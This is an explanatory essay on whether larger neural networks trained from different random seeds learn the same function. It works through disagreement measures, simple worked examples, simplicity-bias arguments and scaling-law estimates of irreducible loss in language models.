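# Do Larger Neural Networks Converge on the Same Learned Function?

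## What it means for two networks to learn the same function

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers to produce a prediction. During training, an optimization procedure starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the predictions fit a set of examples. Because the starting point is random, two training runs on the same data end with different weights. It is less obvious whether the two trained networks also make different predictions, and whether any difference shrinks as networks get larger.

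There is some reason to expect the difference between two networks' learned functions to shrink as the networks get larger. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes the capacity hypothesis, that bigger models are more likely than smaller ones to converge to a shared representation of their data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) points out that language models that fit the distribution of text perfectly would all make the same predictions. Real networks never fit it perfectly, so we need a way to measure how closely their functions match.

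### Weights, functions and random draws

Take a network with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the input and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function σ, and the output adds up the results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + …

Swapping the first two units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but leaves the sum the same for every x. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, all of which compute the same function. Comparing weights one by one can therefore show a large difference between two networks that compute the same function. It is safer to compare their outputs on the same inputs.

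The hypothesis class of an architecture is the set of functions it can compute with some setting of its weights. Widening a layer (giving it more units) usually enlarges this class. It never removes a function, because setting the extra units' outgoing weights to zero reproduces the narrower network. Adding layers is another way to make a network larger.

Training selects one function from the class at random. Fehlauer and colleagues describe an architecture and an optimization procedure as together defining a probability distribution over weights, from which each training run draws one sample. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. It sets the initial weights and, usually, the order of the examples. In image training, it often also sets the augmentation, the random crops and flips applied to the pictures.

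Two networks trained with the same seed can still learn different functions. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, repeatedly trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, while fixing different sources of randomness. On a CPU with nothing fixed, two runs gave different labels to 7.96% of test images. Fixing only the initial weights reduced this to 5.74%, while fixing only the data order left it at 7.87%. With both fixed, the runs were identical. On a GPU, runs with both fixed still disagreed on 3.7% of test images. Parallel hardware does not always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors differ between runs, and in this experiment the weights had diverged within 100 training steps. Training seems to amplify small differences whatever their source, so experiments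 that compare seeds usually measure some hardware noise as well.

### The best possible predictor

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. When predictions are probabilities, the usual choice is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what actually happened. The training loss is the average over the training examples, and the expected loss is the average over the whole distribution they were drawn from.

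Suppose a dealer turns up a red or blue card with equal probability, then tosses a coin. The coin lands heads with probability 0.9 after a red card and 0.6 after a blue card. The task is to give the probability of heads from the card's color. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest possible expected loss, answers 0.9 for red and 0.6 for blue. It still has an average loss of 0.72 bits per toss, called the irreducible loss, because the toss is random even when the coin's bias is known.

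Suppose a small hypothesis class contains only constant functions. The best of them predicts 0.75 for every card and has an expected loss of 0.81 bits. Its excess loss, which is the expected loss minus the irreducible loss, is 0.09 bits. A larger class whose functions can depend on color contains the Bayes-optimal predictor, so its excess loss can fall to zero.

Language modeling has the same structure with more cards. The text so far corresponds to the card, and the next token (a word or a piece of one) corresponds to the coin. The Bayes-optimal predictor is the true probability distribution over next tokens given the preceding text. Nobody knows that distribution for real text, so researchers can only estimate the irreducible loss.

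### Three measures of disagreement in outputs

The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which two networks give different labels, where a network's label is the class with the highest probability. Bhojanapalli and colleagues call this churn. It is easy to interpret, but it ignores everything about the probabilities except which class has the highest. In the card game, the Bayes-optimal predictor and the constant 0.75 predictor both favor heads on both colors, so their churn is zero even though they are different functions. Churn can also exaggerate a trivial difference, since probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 give opposite labels.

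Near-ties of this kind did not explain most of the churn between real networks on the five image datasets that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried. They divided each network's list of class probabilities by its largest entry and compared the complete lists. On all five datasets, the gap on this softer measure was larger than the churn.

A second measure is the expected squared difference, which is the square of the difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over inputs. For the two card predictors, the probability of heads differs by 0.15 on each color, which gives 0.0225. This measure also works for networks that output a plain number instead of probabilities. However, it doesn't account for relative change. Moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 counts the same as moving one from 0.0001 to 0.0101, though the second change makes the event about a hundred times as likely.

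Language-model research mostly needs a measure that registers such ratios, and the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) does:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

This is the expected extra log loss from predicting with q when p generates the data. With the true coin as p and the constant predictor as q, it averages 0.09 bits over the two colors, the same as the excess loss above. When p and q are two trained networks, neither is the true distribution, and the divergence is the extra log loss q would have on average if the data were drawn from p's predictions. It is not symmetric. If p gives heads 0.6 and q gives 0.9, the divergence is 0.45 bits, but swapping them gives 0.33. It also grows without limit as q approaches zero on an outcome to which p gives positive probability.

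Fehlauer and colleagues average the KL divergence over text contexts and pairs of seeds, which gives an expected divergence per token. They prefer this, with good reason, to a common alternative, the correlation between two models' losses on individual tokens. Two untrained models that both output almost uniform probabilities are nearly the same function, yet their correlation is close to zero because their tiny deviations from uniform are noise. Two models that rank all words by frequency but differ in how sharply they favor the common ones have a correlation close to one, even though their probabilities differ. An average over tokens also has a limitation, since a slight disagreement everywhere can give the same value as a severe one on a few rare words. None of these measures compares the networks with the truth, so two networks can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

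### Equal accuracy is not equal function

Suppose two classifiers are each 94% accurate on the same 1,000 inputs, so each makes 60 mistakes. If they make the same 60 mistakes and choose the same wrong labels, they agree on every input. If they never make a mistake on the same input, they disagree on 120. Their labels can therefore differ on 0% to 12% of inputs, but no more, because the classifiers agree whenever both are right. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that the share of differing labels lies between the difference of the two error rates and their sum, capped at 100%.

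Real networks fall well inside that range. Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran standard image classifiers ten times on each of five datasets. In the table, the largest possible disagreement is twice the error rate.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Largest possible share of differing labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of object) | 94.0% | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| SVHN (house-number digits) | 87.2% | 25.7% | 14.3% |
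| ImageNet (1,000 classes of object) | 76.0% | 48.0% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of object) | 73.3% | 53.5% | 26.8% |
| iNaturalist (plant and animal species) | 61.0% | 78.1% | 27.0% |

How often two runs disagree can't be worked out from their accuracy. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 classifiers are less than three points apart in accuracy, but the two CIFAR-100 runs disagree with each other far more often than the two ImageNet runs do. The CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist pairs disagree at almost the same rate, although their accuracies are twelve points apart.

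In the CIFAR-10 runs, a second run also gave a different label on 2.6% of the images the first run classified correctly and on 53.8% of the images it got wrong. The second run therefore repeated the same wrong label on about 46% of the first run's mistakes. If errors were independent, it would have been right on about 94% of those images. The runs share many of their errors, so the fact that two networks "converge" is not by itself evidence that they converge on the truth.

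### Which inputs, and which part of the network

Every number so far is an average over inputs from some distribution, and sameness on that distribution is much weaker than sameness on every input. If the dealer's pack contains a green card that never comes up, two predictors can both be Bayes-optimal and give opposite answers for green, because those answers don't affect the loss. Most possible inputs to an image classifier also never come up, since almost every arrangement of pixels is static that no camera would record. Klabunde and colleagues add that high agreement may only mean that the chosen inputs were easy, and that inputs from outside the training distribution tend to reveal differences.

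The outputs are also only the last layer. At each earlier layer, a network turns an input into a list of activations, its representation of that input. Klabunde and colleagues and Huh and colleagues both stress that two networks can give the same outputs from different representations. But if two networks' outputs differ markedly, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step alone accounts for the difference.

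Representations are harder to compare than outputs. If two classifiers use the same labels in the same order, the third output might mean "cat" in both, but the third hidden unit of one need not correspond to the third hidden unit of the other, and the layers may have different numbers of units. Researchers therefore usually compare how each network arranges a set of inputs relative to one another. Two scores of this kind recur in the literature.

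*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare neural networks. For each network, CKA builds a table of the inner products between the centered activation vectors of every pair of inputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets the CKA score as the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables. The score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two arrangements of activation vectors match up to rotation and overall scale.

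Neighbor overlap is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbors that two representations have in common, averaged over all inputs. Huh and colleagues compared vision models this way, using k = 10 and 1,000 images, where two unrelated representations would score about 0.01.

The scores do not always give the same result. Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend toward alignment with CKA before they switched to comparing nearest neighbors.

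### Same recipe, different width, different developer

Claims that networks "converge" rest on several kinds of comparison, and writers often slide from one to another.

The cleanest comparison keeps the architecture, data and training procedure fixed and changes only the random seed, so any difference between the networks is due to chance. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured this difference, as did Fehlauer and colleagues, who compared five seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Repeating the comparison at several sizes directly tests whether larger networks agree more with one another.

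Comparing a narrow network with a wide one differs from comparing two networks of the same width, because the hypothesis class has changed. In the card game, well-trained constant predictors all end at 0.75, so they agree with one another but disagree with the predictor that uses color. Similarly, a small network can be entirely reproducible and still compute a different function from a large one. Runs can also scatter widely at each width while their average hardly changes between widths.

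Models from different developers differ in nearly everything. The 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared vary in architecture, training objective and dataset. Agreement among such models is more surprising than agreement between models that differ only in random seed. It is also harder to explain, since the developers may have used overlapping data or copied one another's methods. Disagreement is harder to interpret too, because models trained on different data may have different Bayes-optimal predictors, so each model could match its own optimum and still differ from the others. Language models are also difficult to compare in practice because developers split text into tokens differently, and per-token KL divergence is undefined without a common set of tokens.

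## The argument that bigger networks reach a common optimum

Huh and colleagues base the capacity hypothesis on an explanation for convergence that doesn't require models to share an architecture. If a training objective has a globally optimal representation, then, given enough data, larger models should approximate it better because their hypothesis classes are larger. Better optimization should also bring models closer to it. In their diagram, the hypothesis classes of two small models are regions that both miss the optimum, and the models end at different points within them. The regions for two larger models both cover the optimum, so both models end there. Huh and colleagues extend this reasoning to models with different training objectives, provided those objectives have similar minimizers.

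The diagram makes the conclusion look almost inevitable. Written out as premises, though, the argument needs six things to be true:

1. There is one optimal function.
2. Larger hypothesis classes contain it, or at least come closer to it.
3. Training finds the best function in the class.
4. There is enough data for the function with the lowest training loss to be the one with the lowest expected loss.
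5. Two functions near the optimum are near each other.
6. Networks that compute similar functions also have similar representations.

Huh and colleagues explicitly assume that an optimum exists and that there is enough data. The argument's other premises are easier to miss, and some of them fail in networks small enough to solve by hand.

### Fitting x² with very small networks

Let x be drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], let the target be x², and let the loss be squared error. The target contains no noise, so the irreducible loss is zero and the Bayes-optimal predictor is x².

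The smallest network computes a linear function. The best one is the constant 1/3, the average of x², because the curve is symmetric and any slope would add more error on one side of zero than it removed on the other. Its expected loss is 0.0889. Every run that minimizes the loss reaches this constant, so all seeds produce the same wrong function.

The next network adds one hidden unit with the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. Its kink is fixed at x = 0, so the unit is active either for positive x or for negative x. The best fits are 0.233 + 0.4 max(0, x) and its mirror image, 0.233 + 0.4 max(0, −x). Both have a loss of 0.0722, so the seed determines which one a run reaches. The outputs of runs that reach different fits differ by 0.4x, which gives an expected squared difference of 0.0533.

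Two such units, one active on each side of zero, can compute |x| − 1/6. This is the unique best fit, with a loss of 0.0056, so all seeds that reach it produce the same function.

In the diagram, small models disagree and large ones agree. Here the smallest networks also agree, and disagreement first appears when the hypothesis class grows.

### One optimum for each loss and data distribution

With squared error or log loss, the Bayes-optimal predictor is unique on the inputs that actually occur, but it depends on the loss and the data distribution. In the example, switching from squared error to absolute error would change the best constant from 1/3 to 1/4, the median of x². Two perfectly trained networks can therefore disagree even though each is optimal for its own objective, which is why Huh and colleagues need the objectives to have similar minimizers.

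The true conditional distribution can also differ from the best prediction anyone could make from limited data. In the earlier card game, a red card gives heads with probability 0.9. Suppose three red cards have come up, all followed by heads. A statistician who initially thought every possible bias equally likely should now put the probability of heads after a red card at 0.8. Another, who initially trusted the coin to be fair as firmly as if she had already seen ten heads and ten tails, should say 0.57. Both have reasoned correctly from the same three tosses, but they started with different priors (the beliefs held before seeing the data), and only a long run of tosses would bring both of them close to 0.9.

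With limited data, "the optimum" could mean the true distribution, which no network is likely to reach, or the best guess from the data, which depends on something like a prior. A network has no explicit prior, but its architecture, initial weights and training procedure have a similar effect because they make it more likely to learn some functions than others. Two large networks share the second kind of optimum only if these factors also make the same functions more likely in both.

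Even a network that learned the true distribution of its data would not necessarily have learned what produced the data. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish the claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of their observations from the stronger claim that they recover the structure of reality. They argue that the evidence of alignment between models fits the weaker claim equally well. The capacity argument also requires only the weaker claim.

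### Containing the optimum is not selecting it

After a layer is widened, the network can still compute every function it could before, so the lowest loss it can reach never rises and usually falls. For example, a finite number of ReLU units can't compute x² exactly because their output is made of straight pieces, but adding units allows more pieces, which can follow the curve more closely.

However, adding parameters doesn't always enlarge the class of functions a network can compute. A deep linear network, which stacks layers with no nonlinear function between them, can have millions of weights and still compute only linear functions. Its best fit to x² would be the constant 1/3 at any size.

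A bigger problem is that training may miss the best function in the class. Suppose the seed fixes the side on which each unit in the two-unit network is active, and training adjusts only the outgoing weights and the constant. In half of the runs, one unit is active on each side, and training reaches |x| − 1/6. In the other half, both units are active on the same side, and the network can do no better than the one-unit network, although the class contains a much better function.

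The table assumes unlimited data and seeds that fix the sides in this way.

| Network | What the runs learn | Average loss | Average squared difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The constant 1/3 | 0.0889 | 0 |
| One ReLU unit | Either of two mirror-image fits | 0.0722 | 0.0267 |
| Two ReLU units | The symmetric fit in half of runs, a one-sided fit in the rest | 0.0389 | 0.0400 |
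| Ten ReLU units | The symmetric fit in 99.8% of runs | 0.0057 | 0.0003 |

Going from one unit to two nearly halves the average loss but increases the disagreement between runs. Going from two to ten almost removes the disagreement, because ten units are very unlikely to all start on the same side. The reason in the diagram doesn't apply here, since with every kink at zero, ten units can compute exactly the same functions as two. So width can make runs agree more by making training more reliable, even when it doesn't expand the hypothesis class.

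### More units, more perfect fits

So far the networks have had unlimited data. Suppose instead that the training set has only three examples, at x = −1, 0 and 1, with targets 1, 0 and 1. The only function the two-unit network can represent that fits them perfectly is |x|, so any two runs that fit the data perfectly agree at every x.

With many units, and kinks wherever training puts them, |x| still has a training loss of zero. So do functions such as max(0, 2|x| − 1), which stays at zero until x is halfway to either end and then climbs to 1, and min(1, 2|x|), which climbs to 1 by the halfway points and then stays there. The expected losses of these three functions are 0.0333, 0.0125 and 0.2208, and the last is far worse than that of the constant 1/3. The expected squared difference between the second and third functions is 0.3333, more than any of the smaller networks produced.

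A larger class contains better functions, but it also contains more functions that fit the training data equally well, and minimizing the training loss doesn't determine which of them a network learns. This is probably the most serious objection to the capacity argument.

Even in small problems, an enormous number of functions can fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on yes-or-no functions of seven binary variables, which have 128 possible inputs. Training on 64 of these leaves the labels of the other 64 free, so 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target was simple, so something other than the training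 loss was narrowing the choice.

### The reply from simplicity bias

Huh and colleagues anticipate the objection. Their simplicity bias hypothesis is that deep networks tend toward simple fits and "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias." Training would therefore concentrate on fewer perfect fits, even though a larger class might contain more of them. Part of the bias could come from deliberate regularization, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, but they think some of it is present without any such penalty.

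In the three-example problem, one way to measure simplicity is to add up how much the slope changes between −1 and 1. The total is 2 for |x|, 4 for the flat-bottomed function and 8 for the flat-topped one. Every other perfect fit also has a total above 2. A training procedure that always minimized this total would therefore reach |x| from every seed, however many units the network had.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the fullest defense of this idea. He argues that a good learner combines a very flexible hypothesis class with a soft preference for simple solutions, which ranks functions without ruling any out. His main example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, many such polynomials pass through every point, but the line has the lowest penalty. In Wilson's tests on three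 regression problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one at every training set size.

Mingard and colleagues offer a mechanism for neural networks. They drew random weights for untrained networks and recorded which function each network computed. Individual simple functions came up far more often than individual complex ones. There are exponentially more complex functions, but each is exponentially less likely, and these effects roughly cancel in their standard setup. When they spread the initial weights more widely, the bias toward simple functions weakened and the trained networks did worse on simple targets.

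There is good evidence that networks have a simplicity bias, but it is less clear that this bias leads larger networks to the same, correct function, as the capacity argument requires.

The result depends on what counts as simple. On the same three examples, a steep enough penalty of Wilson's kind gives a polynomial very close to x², while minimizing the change of slope gives |x|. Runs that follow the same rule would all agree, but the two groups would differ by about 0.0333. It is easy to believe that two seeds of one architecture share a simplicity bias, but for two different architectures this is an extra assumption.

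A simple fit can also be a worse one. The flat-bottomed function has less than half the expected loss of |x|, and x² itself has the same total change of slope as the flat-bottomed function. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a trade-off between the length of the function's description and the length of the data's description once the function is known. On this account, a network with little data can settle on a simple but spurious shortcut, and it moves to a more complex feature only when there is enough data to justify the extra complexity. They found this progression in networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects more generally that explanations of this kind have a gap because they presuppose that simpler fits are better.

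The simplicity bias also does not always lead to a single function. Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 different initializations for each of three target functions, stopping each run when it first fitted all the training data. The runs reached many different functions. In the networks with a strong simplicity bias, the most common function was typically simpler than the target, so some of the agreement between runs was on an incorrect function.

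The claim that the bias grows with size has mixed support. Wilson cites work in which the data determined fewer directions in weight space for larger trained networks, and other work in which larger language models generated sequences with shorter descriptions. He calls the reason an open question, but suggests that simple solutions take up a growing share of weight space as parameters increase, so that even randomly chosen weights that fit the data would tend to generalize well.

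Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tested that suggestion. They drew random weights until a network classified every training image correctly, then compared such networks with ones trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each computed from a few examples. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, the random networks were about 83% accurate on new images and the properly initialized SGD networks 96.3%. An earlier experiment, which Wilson cites, had found the two methods competitive, but Peleg and Hein traced that result to a poor choice of initial weights for SGD. In their own tests, widening the network improved the SGD networks and left the random ones mostly unchanged, so the benefit of width came from the training procedure. Adding layers made both kinds of network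 worse.

These experiments used no more than 32 training images, and the amount of data matters a great deal. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how many of the weight settings that fit the training set perfectly reach each level of test accuracy. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical network that fit them perfectly was 28.5% accurate on new images, compared with 58.7% for networks trained by gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The accuracies of the perfect fits also fell within a narrower range as the training set grew. Doubling the width of the largest layer changed the typical accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points, far less than adding data did.

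This result supports the capacity argument more on data than on size. Enough examples seem to rule out most of the bad fits. But the networks were small, with every weight restricted to +1 or −1, and networks with similar accuracy can still compute different functions. In the x² problem, going from three evenly spaced examples to five cuts the loss of the fit that joins neighboring points with straight lines from 0.0333 to 0.0021. Using a larger network with the same three examples doesn't produce this improvement.

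### From low loss to similar functions and representations

If two networks are both close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, they must be close to each other, at least on average over the data. With squared error, a network's excess loss is its mean squared distance from the optimum, so a network with low excess loss is close to it. Log loss has a similar property.

Networks that are close to the best function in a restricted class can still differ from each other. The two mirror-image fits differ, although each is the best that one ReLU unit can do. Their average, 0.233 + 0.2|x|, has a loss of 0.0589, which is lower than that of either fit, but no one-unit network can compute it. The capacity argument therefore requires networks whose loss is near the irreducible loss, not just networks that training has stopped improving.

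The final step, from functions to representations, doesn't follow from the others. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show this for deep linear networks. If one layer's weights are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the output stays the same but the representation between the layers changes. Almost all weight settings with the lowest loss therefore have representations that do not match across networks. However, they also prove that, in an idealized model of SGD, training ends at solutions whose representations do match, up to rotation and scale, even across networks of different widths and depths.

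They stress that neither capacity nor simplicity can cause the match, since every solution computes the same function. Instead, noisy, finite training steps cause it by acting like an extra penalty on the size of the gradients, which favors one kind of solution. Adding weight decay or making the steps infinitely small can destroy the match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, propose more generally that the training procedure, objective, sample size and model class each affect which forms of representational agreement recur across runs.

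### Agreement on a wrong answer

The capacity hypothesis is most plausible when networks are large, data are plentiful and training is reliable. But each increase in size doesn't necessarily bring separate runs closer together. In the x² example, disagreement was zero for the linear network, rose with one unit and again with two, almost vanished with ten, and could rise to a much higher level with many movable units and only three examples. Variance between runs can also peak at an intermediate size in real networks. Agreement could therefore appear to rise or fall with size, depending on which two sizes a researcher compared.

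Networks can also agree without being near the optimum, as the linear networks showed. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA score of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity can't have come from approaching an optimum. The study attributes it to their shared architecture.

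## How low loss limits disagreement between language models

A short calculation shows that the gap between each model's log loss and the irreducible loss, the lowest loss possible, limits how much two language models can disagree.

### From excess loss to a limit on disagreement

Let p be the true distribution over the next token in some context, and let q be a model's prediction. If the next token turns out to be y, the model's loss has two parts:

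−log q(y) = −log p(y) + log [p(y)/q(y)]

Averaged over tokens drawn from p, the first part is the entropy of the next token, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The second part is KL(p‖q). Averaging again over contexts gives:

expected loss = entropy of the text + expected KL(p‖q)

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that this identity is exact for any model. The entropy does not depend on the model's predictions, so it is the irreducible loss, and the KL divergence is the excess loss. The formulas below are simplest in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

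The next step converts this divergence into total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

The total variation distance between two distributions over the next token is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. If the distance between two models' predictions is 0.2, for example, their probabilities that the next token is a verb differ by at most 20 percentage points.

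By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, TV(p, q) is at most √(KL(p‖q)/2), with the divergence in nats. In the card game, the constant predictor's average divergence of 0.09 bits is 0.063 nats, so its average distance from the truth can't exceed 0.18, and it is actually 0.15.

Unlike KL divergence, total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two models is at most the sum of their distances from the true distribution. If each model has an excess loss of e nats per token, each is on average within √(e/2) of the true distribution, and the average distance between the models is at most twice that, or √(2e). These bounds hold for averages over contexts because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

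| Excess loss of each model (nats per token) | Limit from √(2e) | Largest distance actually possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1 (no constraint) | 0.80 |

When the excess loss is small, two models can nearly reach this limit, as in predicting a fair coin. If one model gives heads a probability of 0.599 and another gives 0.401, each has an excess loss of 0.02 nats, and the distance between them is 0.198. The models also favor opposite outcomes, so low loss doesn't limit how often models choose different labels when outcomes are nearly tied.

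The square root makes strong agreement expensive. To halve the limit on disagreement, both models have to cut their excess loss to a quarter.

### Why KL divergence between models has no such limit

Suppose a text always continues with the token A. One model gives A a probability of 0.98 and gives 0.02 to B, which never occurs. Its excess loss is 0.02 nats. A second model gives B a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so its excess loss is practically zero. The total variation distance between the two models is only 0.02, but the KL divergence from the first to the second is 4.5 nats. If the second model gave B a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite.

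Log loss penalizes a model for putting too little probability on tokens that occur. Whether an impossible token gets 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰ hardly affects the loss, but it can greatly affect the KL divergence between two models. Standard language models never output an exact zero, apart from rounding, so infinite divergence is mainly a theoretical concern, but very large values are possible. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) note in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* that the divergence can exceed 8 bits per byte, even though a byte is 8 bits.

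A different measure based on KL divergence does have a limit. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) combine several models into a pool by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. They define the spread as the models' average loss minus the pool's loss, and show that it equals the average KL divergence from the pool to each model. The pool can't have a lower expected loss than the Bayes-optimal predictor, so the spread can't exceed the models' average excess loss. In the example with A and B, the spread and the average excess loss are both 0.01 nats.

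For two models with predictions q₁ and q₂, the spread is the average of −log Σ√(q₁(y)q₂(y)). A spread of at most e forces the two distributions to overlap, which gives the values of √(1 − exp(−2e)) in the last column of the table above. Real models usually differ by much less than the limit allows. In groups of models that differed only in seed, the spread was about 5% to 15% of the estimated excess loss, so most of the error was common to all the models in a group.

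### The missing lower estimate of entropy

Applying the limit to real models requires knowing their excess loss, which is their loss minus the entropy of text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) explains that a model's loss on text it has not seen before gives an upper estimate of that entropy. Because excess loss is larger if the entropy is lower, a limit on disagreement requires a lower estimate, which no model's loss can provide.

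A model's confidence also doesn't show whether a lower loss is possible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often things happen, and still miss information in the context. The constant card predictor gives heads a probability of 0.75, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The entropy of its predictions is 0.81 bits, exactly equal to its loss. You can't tell from its predictions that another predictor could reach a loss of 0.72 bits.

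Researchers therefore extrapolate. They train models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fit a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as both increase. The usual form is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As both grow without limit, the predicted loss approaches E, so E is the estimate of irreducible loss. The standard method, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), fits the five constants by minimizing the gap between the logarithms of predicted and observed losses, with a penalty that limits the influence of outliers. Because the search can stop at a poor solution, the method repeats it from 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result.

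Hoffmann and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 with Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, and estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit using data reconstructed from the original plots. They found that the original optimizer had stopped too early and that rounding in the published constants had biased the formula's predictions. The reported confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, because intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 experiments and Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500. The revised estimate of E was about 1.82.

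For a model with a loss of 1.90 on the same text, that revision would reduce the excess loss from 0.21 to 0.08 nats and the limit on disagreement from 0.65 to 0.40, even though the model hadn't changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's recommended balance between model size and data holds up well. But that recommendation concerns how the loss falls, and a fit can describe the fall well while getting the constant E wrong. *Skaling* (2026) calls E "only weakly identified," because changes in the other constants can compensate for a change in E.

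### How the estimate depends on formula, corpus and tokenizer

The estimated floor, or irreducible loss, can change completely with the formula used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to losses on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial irreducible loss, while the Farseer formula gave almost none. The Farseer result is worth taking seriously because, as the paper points out, many sequences in code have only one continuation in practice. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions.

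The limiting loss also depends on the corpus and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) estimated this limit for several models from how their loss falls with more context. For one model, OLMo, the limit was 2.20 nats per token on Wikipedia, 2.40 on C4 (a collection of web pages) and 3.28 on poetry. Of four models compared on C4, DCLM had the highest limit per token, at 2.70 nats, but the lowest per character, at 0.71 bits, because its tokens were longer. A figure such as 1.69 nats per token is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the corpus and tokenizer.

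Irreducible loss also depends on how much text a model can read before it predicts. Claude Shannon concluded from guessing games with people that entropy per character stops falling after about 100 characters of context, but *Large language models and the entropy of English* reports structure over much longer distances. Two models with different context lengths therefore have different Bayes-optimal predictors.

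### How close current models are

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recently estimated the loss floor for web text. They scored models on English pages from an August 2026 web crawl, which reduced the chance that the models had seen the pages in training. They fitted a common floor to 28 groups of models from five families. Their best estimate was 0.317 nats per byte, but values from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted nearly as well. They lowered the top of this range to 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best model they tested, had already reached that loss.

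A token in the Qwen models averages about 4.8 bytes on these pages. Using this figure for every model gives the following limits on the average total variation distance between two models that both have the listed loss.

| Model | Loss (nats per byte) | Limit if the floor is 0.260 | Limit if the floor is 0.317 | Limit if the floor is 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | None | 0.86 | 0.77 |
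| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0 |

With the best estimate of the floor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has an excess loss of about 0.08 nats per token, and two models with that excess loss could differ by at most 0.40 on average. This constrains disagreement only loosely. Across the range of floors, the limit runs from 0.84 to 0. The zero comes from setting the floor equal to the model's own loss, so it isn't evidence of perfect prediction.

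The higher floor estimates deserve caution. An earlier fit put the floor for C4 at 0.437 nats per byte, but GLM-4.5-Base scored 0.417 on C4 and DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 0.430. Either the estimate was too high or these models had seen some of the test pages, which date from 2019. Overestimating the floor makes the excess loss look too small and the limit on disagreement look too strong.

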